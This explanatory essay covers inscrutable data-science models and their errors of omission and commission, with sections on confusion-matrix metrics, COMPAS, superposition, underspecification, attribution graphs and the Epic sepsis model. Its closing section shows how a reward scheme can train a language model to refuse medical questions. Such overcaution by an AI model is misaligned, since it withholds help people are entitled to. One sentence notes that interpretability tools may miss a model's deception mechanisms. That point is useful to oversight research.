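# Inscrutable data-science models and their errors of omission and commission

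## What are inscrutable models, and what are errors of omission and commission?

A trained model is a function whose parameters an algorithm has fitted to data, so no person wrote its rule. Hospitals, lenders, police forces and courts use such models to inform decisions about individual people. Many are inscrutable, meaning their rules are too complex for a person to follow, even with full access to them. A model makes an error of omission when it fails to output something it should have, such as a diagnosis, and an error of commission when it outputs something it should not have, such as a false alarm or an invented fact. Inscrutability makes both errors harder to catch, because nobody can check a result by retracing the steps that led to it.

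### From examples to decisions

A junk-mail filter, the example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, is a simple case. The developers start with examples: old emails, each with the label "spam" or "not spam". They describe each email by its features, which are measurable properties such as the number of links it contains. The model then turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. In logistic regression, the method behind Google's filter, the formula is

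score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here the x's are the features of one email, and b and the w's are the parameters. Before training, the parameters have arbitrary values, so the scores are useless. The training algorithm compares the scores with the labels, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until further adjustments no longer reduce it. The developers then fix the parameters and test the model on examples they held back from training.

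A score is not yet a decision. For that the developers choose a threshold. If one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the junk folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. (Where to put the threshold depends on which mistakes cost more.)

Medical models work the same way. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A common recommendation is to consider advanced surgery when the estimate reaches 10%. A later study tested ADNEX on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Such tests matter because in practice a model is used only on new cases, which may differ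 from those it was fitted to.

A large language model is also built by fitting parameters to data, but its task is to predict the next piece of a text. By predicting one piece after another, it produces whole answers, summaries and advice. The junk-mail filter has two possible outputs, and anyone with the right label can mark each one right or wrong. A language model has no fixed list of answers, and a single reply may contain twenty statements, some true and some false, and still lack the one the reader needed.

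### What makes a model inscrutable

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas define a model as inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Others have since cited this definition.

They tie this complexity to four mathematical properties. A linear model is easy to follow because its output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. If each extra year in a job adds the same amount to a credit score, anyone can extrapolate. A monotonic relationship always runs in one direction, so more years in a job never lower the score. In a continuous model, a small change in an input never produces a sudden jump in the output. The fourth property, dimensionality, is the number of variables, and people lose track of how variables interact as that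 number grows. A model with thousands of variables, in which the effect of each depends on the values of the others, is too complex to work through by hand.

Selbst and Barocas propose testing whether a person can run the model in their head, a property that the computer scientist Zachary Lipton named simulatability. Someone who can work out the correct output from any set of inputs understands the model completely in this sense, while someone who can do so for only a few of the variables understands it in part. Selbst and Barocas admit that this is a low bar, since a person could meet it without knowing why the rule is what it is. They add that a model that works on images can also be hard to understand because it may build its own features that match no human concept, so that even the terms of its rule have no names.

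People often use "opaque" or "black box" for problems that have little to do with complexity. Selbst and Barocas, extending an earlier taxonomy by Jenna Burrell, distinguish these problems. One is secrecy, which disclosure would solve. A company may withhold a scoring formula as a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it, and the people it scores may not know that the score exists. Another is lack of training. A judge who cannot read source code gains little from seeing it but can call in an expert who reads it easily, whereas even experts cannot understand an inscrutable model.

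People most often miss the distinction between a rule nobody can follow and a rule that makes no intuitive sense. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to someone by the fruit that person eats at breakfast. Such a rule would fit in one sentence and anyone could apply it, but it lacks a reason why it should hold. The remedy for an inscrutable model is a usable description of its rule, whereas the remedy for the fruit rule is an account of how it came about and why anyone should rely on it. Selbst and Barocas add a warning relevant to detecting errors: people who get to read a rule tend to judge it by intuition, which helps least with the unexpected patterns for which organisations value machine learning.

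### Omission and commission

The distinction between errors of commission and omission comes from management theory. Russell Ackoff, a professor at the Wharton School, defined an error of commission as doing something that should not have been done, and an error of omission as not doing something that should have been done. In *Why Few Organizations Adopt Systems Thinking* (2006), he illustrated both with Kodak. The company made an error of commission when it bought Sterling Drugs, which it later had to sell at a heavy loss, and an error of omission when it passed up the chance to buy Xerox. Ackoff thought errors of omission were usually more important, and he pointed out that accounting systems record only errors of commission.

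Similarly, when a diagnostic model raises a false alarm, a further test comes back clear and reveals the error. If the model fails to flag a patient who is ill, the patient may go home, and no one records the mistake until the illness becomes apparent.

Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, used Ackoff's definitions to sort publicly reported failures of AI systems. They divided the errors into three stages, which are input, processing and output (the actions available to the system). Each stage has errors of omission and errors of commission, and the resulting six categories contain 28 factors in total.

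| Stage | Omission | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Amazon's hiring tool rated women's CVs lower, probably because its training data held too few women | Flight software on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the nose down on erratic readings from a single sensor |
| Processing | A self-driving Uber vehicle detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her but did not predict the collision in time to brake | A camera system at a Scottish football ground followed the referee's bald head instead of the ball |
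| Output | Robots running a Japanese hotel had no way to refer an unusual request to a person | An Amazon Echo speaker sent a recording of a couple's conversation to one of their contacts |

An investigator using the grid first rules out faults in the input, then faults in the processing, and only then looks at the output. Chanda and Banerjee concede that without this order, several of their cases would fit more than one cell.

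The grid sorts causes, and the cause of a failure need not be of the same kind as the failure itself. A traffic camera in eastern China got a driver fined for holding a phone when he was only scratching his face. To the driver this was a false accusation, which is a commission. Chanda and Banerjee class it as an omission in the input, because the system did not register that his hand was empty. They also trace an invented fact from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to an omission. It answered that a blade of grass has one eye, and the internet text it was trained on rarely states anything as obvious as which things have eyes. Someone repairing a system needs to know the cause, but the error in the output is what matters to the patient, the driver or the reader of an answer.

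### Counting the two errors

Ackoff's two types of error correspond to existing statistical terms when applied to a model's outputs, though Chanda and Banerjee do not make this connection. For a model with yes-or-no outputs, an error of omission is a false negative, such as failing to flag an ill patient, and an error of commission is a false positive, such as flagging a healthy patient.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. A model flags 80 patients, and 35 of those are ill.

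| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 905 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model has made 15 omissions and 45 commissions. Recall is the share of ill patients the model flags, which is 35 out of 50, or 70%. Every omission lowers it. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill, which is 35 out of 80, or about 44%, and commissions lower it. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 patients the model classifies correctly. It correctly classifies 35 ill patients and 905 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 94%.

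A model that flags nobody is right about all 950 healthy patients and wrong about all 50 ill ones. Its accuracy is 95%, one percentage point higher than that of the model that found 35 of the ill patients, but its recall is zero. Google's guidance for developers gives a more extreme example in which only 1% of cases are positive, so a model that always predicts "negative" is 99% accurate.

High accuracy can conceal errors of omission when the thing to be found is rare. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) describes models that look for plasma cells in bone marrow samples, a step in diagnosing the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a sample, so a model can be highly accurate overall while missing many of the plasma cells on which the diagnosis depends.

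A model can also be about equally accurate for two groups of people while making very different errors about each. Chanda and Banerjee quote an analysis of COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its accuracy was 67.0% for white defendants and 63.8% for black defendants. It made errors of commission, wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend, for 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 23.5% of the white ones. It made errors of omission, failing to predict that a defendant would reoffend, for 47.7% of the white defendants who did reoffend and 28.0% of the black ones.

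Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Van Calster and colleagues note that false negatives and false positives in medicine almost always have different consequences, and that failing to refer a woman with ovarian cancer for advanced surgery is typically worse than referring a woman who does not have the cancer.

All these figures depend on somebody knowing the right answer. In Gitau's field, experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells, and if developers settle the label by majority vote, the finished data set doesn't record the disagreement. Whether a model has "missed" such a cell then depends partly on who labelled it.

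The difficulty is greater with free text. Precision still has a fairly natural meaning, the share of an answer's statements that are correct. Recall requires a list of everything the answer should have contained, which usually doesn't exist until an expert writes one. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, shows how loose the working definitions are. Its instructions to a language model acting as judge define hallucination, the usual word for a language model's errors of commission, as fabricated or unverifiable information. Omissions include missing context and caveats, and are rated on a scale from 1 to 10.

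An answer can be accurate in every statement and still leave out information the reader needs. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that was asked how the makers of a scientific instrument had tested its microphone. The system correctly named all four types of measurement but left out the calibration settings, the equipment and the test conditions. These details were in the source, and nobody could interpret or repeat the tests without them.

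Scoring the two errors separately can show that omissions do more harm. *IatroBench* (2026) tested clinical answers from six language models and rated the harm from each type of error. An empty answer scored 4 for omission harm. Mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 across the models, while mean commission harm was below 0.5 for four models and at most 0.61 for the other two.

### Means of accountability

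If nobody can follow a model's rule, people need other grounds for deciding whether to trust it. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) distinguish explanation, empirical evidence and theoretical guarantees.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues define an explanation as an account, in terms a person can understand, of how particular inputs led to a particular decision. It should answer questions such as which factors weighed most, or whether a loan applicant would have got the loan with a higher income. It doesn't require following the model's whole rule. An investigator can change one input, run the model again and compare the results, so even an inscrutable model may allow some explanation of a single decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think explanation is best suited to problems whose aims nobody has fully specified and whose inputs may be wrong. Providing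 explanations takes engineering effort, and insisting on them may mean giving up a more accurate model.

Empirical evidence is a record of performance, for instance that an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots. Recall and precision are evidence of this kind. Some faults, including subtle discrimination, appear only in aggregate results. But aggregate results cannot show who was at fault in a particular case, and collecting them means waiting for some of the harm to happen.

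A theoretical guarantee is a proof, and people trust encryption on this basis, without an explanation of each message or a count of past failures. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call guarantees the gold standard where both the problem and its solution can be stated formally, which they judge impossible in most cases. For example, proving that a diagnostic model never misses a plasma cell would require an exact definition of a plasma cell, and the specialists do not agree on one.

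## Why can't we read a model's reasons from its parameters?

Anyone with full access to a trained model can print its parameters and, given enough time, recompute any of its outputs by hand. This is enough to see why the junk-mail filter sent an email to the junk folder, because each weight shows how much one feature counts. But in a larger model, most parameters mean nothing individually.

### Interactions between features

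Logistic regression adds up the contributions of the features separately, so 100 features need 100 weights. But the effect of one feature often depends on another. A dose of a drug may be safe for most patients but dangerous for those with weak kidneys. Giving every pair of features its own joint effect takes another 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 weights, and every group of three another 161,700. A set of 100 features has 2^100 subsets, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion subsets per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

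No model stores a parameter for each subset. A neural network, the kind of model behind language models and most image recognition, produces interactions indirectly, through layers of simple units. Typically a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose two features can each be 0 or 1, and a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, so neither feature has any effect without the other. Units in the next layer combine the outputs of many such units, and after dozens of layers the effect of one feature may depend on nearly all the rest, with no single weight representing that dependence.

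Experimental scientists avoid the problem by studying few conditions at a time. Michael Brodie, a researcher at Harvard's Data Systems Laboratory, notes in *A data science axiology* (2023) that testing every combination of N yes-or-no conditions takes 2^N cases. He estimates that most experiments involve fewer than ten conditions, and ten require 1,024 cases. Google's language model Switch Transformer has more than 1.6 trillion parameters. A model need not use most of the possible interactions, but finding out which ones matter can itself take an impractical amount of computation.

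### Superposition

If each unit in a network stood for one concept, people could ignore the individual weights and read the network as a diagram of concepts. In practice a concept is usually spread over many units, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has units. (A feature in this sense is a property that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French", and not a column in the input data.)

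Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in very small networks. Each network had to compress M features into N numbers, with N smaller than M, and then restore the features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the equations:

x = W f

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Here f is the list of M feature values, W is a table of weights, x is the compressed list of N numbers, f′ is the restored list, and b is a list of adjustments. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

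The smallest case has two features and one unit, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0, so that x = f₁ − f₂. If only the first feature is present, x is 1 and the network correctly restores (1, 0). If only the second is present, x is −1 and the network correctly restores (0, 1). If both are present, however, x is 0 and the network outputs (0, 0). When each feature occurs independently in 1% of inputs, both occur together in one input in 10,000, so sharing the unit adds little error on average. But a person who sees a value of 0 in the unit cannot tell whether both features were present or neither was.

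Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks arrange their features in regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and opposite pairs like this one. In a pentagon, five features share two units, and their directions lie 72 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, a feature with a value of 1 also produces a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each of its two neighbours. Setting b to −0.31 removes the false readings but also lowers the true one to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the same trade-off in general terms. It also reports that a single linear map, the simplest method of reading features back, can recover every combination of active features only if the number of units grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once.

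These networks are tiny, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results apply to real ones. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, though it fits how their units respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts.

### Underspecification

Training data and test results can't always substitute for reading a model's parameters. If several rules fit the data, we can't tell which one the model learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, which describes how training can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently in use.

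A made-up example shows how this happens. A logistic regression model estimates the probability of an illness from two yes-or-no features, which are whether the patient has a certain symptom and whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test. At the hospital that supplied the data, doctors ordered the test for every patient with the symptom and for nobody else. The two features are therefore equal in every record, and the data determine only the sum of their weights. Suppose the sum is 4 and b is −2. However the sum is divided, the model gives 0.88 to patients with the symptom and 0.12 to the others, and every version gets the same score on held-out records from that hospital. At a second hospital, where doctors order the test on other grounds, the versions come apart:

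| Weight on symptom | Weight on test | Patient with symptom, no test | Patient with test, no symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

If the symptom is the real sign of illness, the model in the bottom row makes errors of both kinds. It misses ill patients who have not had the test and raises false alarms about healthy patients who have. Chance determines which version the developers get. Because the two features are always equal during training, the algorithm changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its arbitrary starting value.

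With two weights, anyone who looked would spot the trouble. A network with billions of weights offers no such shortcut, and the test score gives no warning. (Some of the models that tie may also be simple enough to read.)

### Patterns without a human concept

In *A framework for understanding data science* (2024), Brodie uses a network that labels pictures of bananas to illustrate that a model's rule contains no human concepts. Training ties the word "banana" to a pattern in the images, and people bring the concept of a banana to the result. The pattern may not be what people would point to if asked how they recognise a banana.

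Addition is a well-studied case. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, some features respond to the rough size of the numbers and make answers in the right range more likely. Others work like a lookup table and, for numbers ending in 6 and 9, make answers ending in 5 more likely. Together these produce 95, and almost no feature represents the whole answer until the last layers. The study did not find the method children learn at school, which is to add the units, carry and then add the tens.

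People can follow this method once somebody has described it, but describing it was hard. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" after looking at examples of text that activated it, but the feature responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They caught the mistake because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. No complete list of inputs exists for the features that a model uses on medical notes or legal arguments, so a wrong label there could easily go unnoticed.

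### Is inscrutability inherent?

Brodie (2024) answers by comparing data science with experimental science. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson had a theory that predicted how the particle would decay, and they designed the experiment to look for those decays, so they knew in advance what each possible result would mean. In data science, when the output arrives, people still don't know whether the trained model carried out the analysis its developers intended or what the output means for the real problem. Brodie holds that data science based on AI has no theory with which to answer either question, so people have to validate the results by outside means.

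His main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Nobody can work out from its parameters why a predicted structure should be right. Biologists rely on it because they can compare its predictions with laboratory measurements, such as those from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules with an electron beam.

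AlphaFold's later record mostly supports Brodie. The system does give each prediction a confidence score, and *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) credits these scores with making much new research possible. It also describes a continuing effort to compare predictions with newly measured structures. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites evidence that even high-confidence predictions contain errors that the scores do not reveal. One study it cites compared predictions with 74 structures of G protein-coupled receptors, a family of proteins in cell membranes. AlphaFold 3 got the overall shape of the receptors right but often misplaced the smaller molecules that bind to them. The 2026 paper also notes that predictions vastly outnumber the experiments that laboratories can run, which weakens Brodie's remedy. Most users of a prediction therefore rely on checks of other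 proteins.

But Brodie overstates the contrast with science. Physicists have long used Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result by random sampling, and some of these were also too complex for anyone to follow in practice. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) credits the philosopher Paul Humphreys with noticing the parallel about thirty years ago. The lack of a theory may also be temporary. In *A data science axiology*, Brodie says it is "yet to be determined" whether data science is inherently inscrutable, and suggests a theory could begin to emerge within a few decades.

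*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) rejects the complaint that models are inscrutable as a category error. People decide to build a system, choose its purpose and judge it good enough to use, and Kroll argues that they must have had reasons for that judgement which others can examine. He describes two ways to understand a system without tracing its mechanism. Reviewers can study its design, asking what the requirements were, who set them, and which alternatives the designers rejected and why. They can also study its inputs, outputs and effects, as ProPublica's journalists did when they compared the errors that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, made about black and white defendants. Kroll calls it malpractice for a company to deploy a system without examining it in these ways.

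Kroll concedes that models learned from data are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism, but he calls the barrier illusory because owners who want to understand a system can run experiments, collect new data or design it differently. One of his own examples shows where this gets difficult. A lender's model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes, and Kroll says that reviewers should reject a model that scores people by their clothes. They first have to discover that it does, which is easy if clothing is a listed input but much harder if the model receives a photograph.

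Underspecification raises the same difficulty. Suppose the second hospital buys the model that puts all its weight on the blood test. The design documents describe a sensible purpose and a reasonable choice of data, and the model worked well at the first hospital. A reviewer who followed Kroll's advice could approve it, and it would then miss patients. Kroll could reply that the second hospital should have tested the model on its own patients first. That is sound advice, and it settles who is at fault, but a test only reveals the failures it happens to cover. Anyone who could read the weights would see at once which patients were in danger.

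Brodie and Kroll largely answer different questions. Brodie asks whether anyone can explain how a model reached its output, while Kroll asks whether anyone can be held accountable for using it. A hospital may be unable to say why its model passed over a particular patient and still owe that patient an account of why it relied on the model. *Transparency as design publicity*, which builds on Kroll's paper, likewise finds that the debate depends mostly on what people mean by "explaining" and "understanding" a model. Brodie and Kroll are close on what to do in practice, since Kroll's study of outcomes is a form of the outside validation that Brodie demands. They disagree mainly about how much is lost when the mechanism stays hidden, and the evidence on that comes from attempts to uncover it.

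### Reverse-engineering a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's internal activity to work out the steps by which it produces its outputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as experimental. Researchers propose that certain internal variables matter, predict what should happen if those variables change, and then change them to test the prediction.

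Because of superposition, researchers first need something easier to interpret than single units. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. They run the original model on a large amount of text and record the outputs of one layer as a list of numbers x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list a, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it. In the simplest version, training minimises

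‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises having many active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of a is a candidate feature. To label it, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, and to test the label they strengthen or suppress the feature in the original model and watch the output. By mid-2024 they could do this for models with billions of parameters, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

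Barez and colleagues note that some of the resulting features never activate, some duplicate others, and some change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. The extra network also may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary units of language models give as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoders do.

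A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active in a layer but not how they lead to the output. Attribution graphs, the method of Ameisen and colleagues, trace those connections for one prompt at a time. A language model contains attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and layers of units that process the information at each position. The method replaces the second kind:

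1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the layers of units. Each of its features reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the original layers, which gives a "replacement model" built from features that people can try to label.
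3. For the prompt under study, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the correction forces it to.
4. They draw a graph whose nodes are the pieces of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from feature s to feature t is aₛ × wₛₜ, the activity of s times the weight connecting them. If s has an activity of 2 and the weight is 0.5, then s contributes 1 to t.
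5. They remove the nodes with little influence on the output, group similar features by hand, and label the groups.
6. They suppress or strengthen features in the original model to check whether the effects match the graph.

In one test, the prompt named an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. A small 18-layer language model, which the researchers studied alongside Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that favour the letters D, A and G in the right positions, to the answer.

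Ameisen and colleagues measured how much of the original models' behaviour the method recovers:

| What they measured | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How often the replacement model chose the same next piece of text as the original, before any correction | The 18-layer model, on prompts it got right with less than 80% confidence | 50% |
| Average error in reproducing the layers' outputs | The 18-layer model | about 11.5% |
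| The same error | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Share of the influence on the output that ran through features and not through errors | One example graph | 61% |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing it from the original model | Pairs of features | 0.72 |

A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs capture something real. The predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change, but became considerably less accurate over later layers. Removing minor nodes cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

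The graphs sometimes leave out what an investigator would want to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B", 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945. That step depends on attention, which the method copies from the model without explaining. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) filled part of this gap by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features. In another case, the model refused a garbled request to write malicious software. Almost every node for the garbled words was an error node, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also show only active features by default, so if a model invents an answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" feature, that feature does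 not appear unless the researchers already suspect it and add it.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, have since replicated and extended the method. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to label features, which is slow to do by hand. This saves time, but the language model is itself inscrutable, and the mistakes over addition show how easily a plausible label can be wrong.

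As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still found that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and that the most detailed methods can take an impractical amount of computation on the largest models. They also suggest that some inscrutability may be inherent, because translating a whole network's activity into a description people can follow always discards information. Nobody knows how much of the lost information matters.

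Researchers are also mostly studying the replacement, not the model itself. Two networks can give the same outputs by different methods, so a mechanism in one may be absent from the other. Barez and colleagues point out that if researchers look for a mechanism of deception in a replacement and find nothing, they have shown only that they did not find one there. Likewise, if the second hospital searched a replacement for a much larger diagnostic model and found no signs that the model relied on which tests doctors had ordered, the model might still rely on that information.

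## How do models leave out what matters?

Omissions can arise at any stage of a model's development, from the choice of training data to the grading of its answers. Investigators can often find the cause by comparing the model's outputs with independently established answers, without reading its parameters.

### Missing and rare patterns

A model cannot learn a pattern that is missing from its training data. If one patient in 10,000 has a certain kind of tumour, a sample of n patients has a (1 − 1/10,000)^n chance of including no one with it. For the 5,909 patients behind ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, that chance is about 55%. Even accurate data can leave out whole groups of patients. *A framework for understanding data science* gives the example of medical models trained on white Western patients, which may fit those patients well and others poorly.

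A few examples may not be enough either. At each step of training, logistic regression changes the weight on a feature x by

change = r × average of [(label − score) × x]

where the label is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, and r sets the size of the steps. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 patients have a rare sign, that all ten are ill, and that the model gives them a score of 0.1. With r = 0.1, the weight on the sign grows by 0.1 × (10/100,000) × 0.9 = 0.000009 per step. After 10,000 steps it is still only about 0.09, and if nothing else changes, the score of a patient with the sign has risen from 0.10 to 0.11. Some training algorithms take larger steps for rare features. The weight then depends on ten patients, who may have something else in common by chance.

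A model sometimes leaves out information because it never received it. An AI scribe that drafts clinical notes from the audio of a consultation cannot record what nobody says aloud, such as the strength printed on a medicine box. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that also received video of simulated medication histories. Out of 2,160 details, it left out 10 and got 36 wrong.

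### Failures hidden by an average

One label often covers several kinds of case, and a good average score can hide failure on one of them. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air from around the lung, and about 80% of the pneumothorax images in a large public data set showed one. A network trained on this data set had an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The network's AUC was 0.94 on cases with a tube and 0.77 on cases without one.

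The patients without a tube are the ones who still need a diagnosis. If a model found 95% of 800 treated cases and half of 200 untreated ones, its overall recall would still be 86%. The data set had no label for the tube, so nobody could calculate recall for each group until Oakden-Rayner's team added the label by hand.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on large public collections of chest X-rays and measured how often the networks reported "no finding" for patients who were ill. In the largest collection, from a Boston hospital, this error was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

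The cause is less clear. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that the same pattern could appear if the groups differed in how common disease was or in how accurate their labels were. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, so label errors are plausible. If Bernhardt and colleagues are right, both the size of the gap and the remedy are uncertain.

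### Missed cases leave no record

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill and that doctors scan only the patients a model flags. The model flags 60 of the ill patients, and the scans confirm the illness. The other 40 go home, and unless they come back, the hospital's records list them as healthy. Recall calculated from the records is 60 out of 60, or 100%, but the true recall is 60%. If the developers retrain the model on these records, the training data will label the 40 missed patients as healthy.

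Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) described this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant would offend before trial only if the judge releases that person, so the records contain no outcomes for the people judges detained. Filling the gap with the outcomes of similar defendants who were released is risky, because the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that is not in the records.

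The researchers proposed a partial solution that uses differences between judges. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90% of defendants. The researchers let the model choose more people to detain from that 90%, until only 80% of all defendants remain free. The records show what happened to everyone who remains, so the researchers can compare the model with a judge who releases 80%. This works if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. It also requires decision-makers who differ in leniency, so it wouldn't work in a hospital where every doctor follows the same alerts.

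### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, fitted a sepsis model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it on a large scale. The model was a form of logistic regression, so its rule was simple enough to study, but the model was proprietary and little information about its performance was public.

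Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, and compared the scores that the model gave before sepsis began with the patients' later diagnoses. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

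| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays but caught only 33% of sepsis cases (its recall). Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its precision). Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Many of the correct alerts also gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of them, or 7% of all sepsis cases, were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

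Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it, which the study had not done. A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. In October 2022 the medical news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

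*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later examined the original model on about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan and showed why doctors' orders mattered. The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied largely on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it was least useful for the patients they had overlooked.

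### Rewards that favour silence

After a language model's initial training, developers adjust it by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 point, a dangerous one loses 30, and a polite refusal earns 0.2. If the model's answer to a medical question would be helpful 95% of the time and dangerous 5%, the expected reward for answering is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55. This is lower than the reward for refusing, so training favours refusal. If a refusal that left a patient in danger lost 2 points, training would favour answering.

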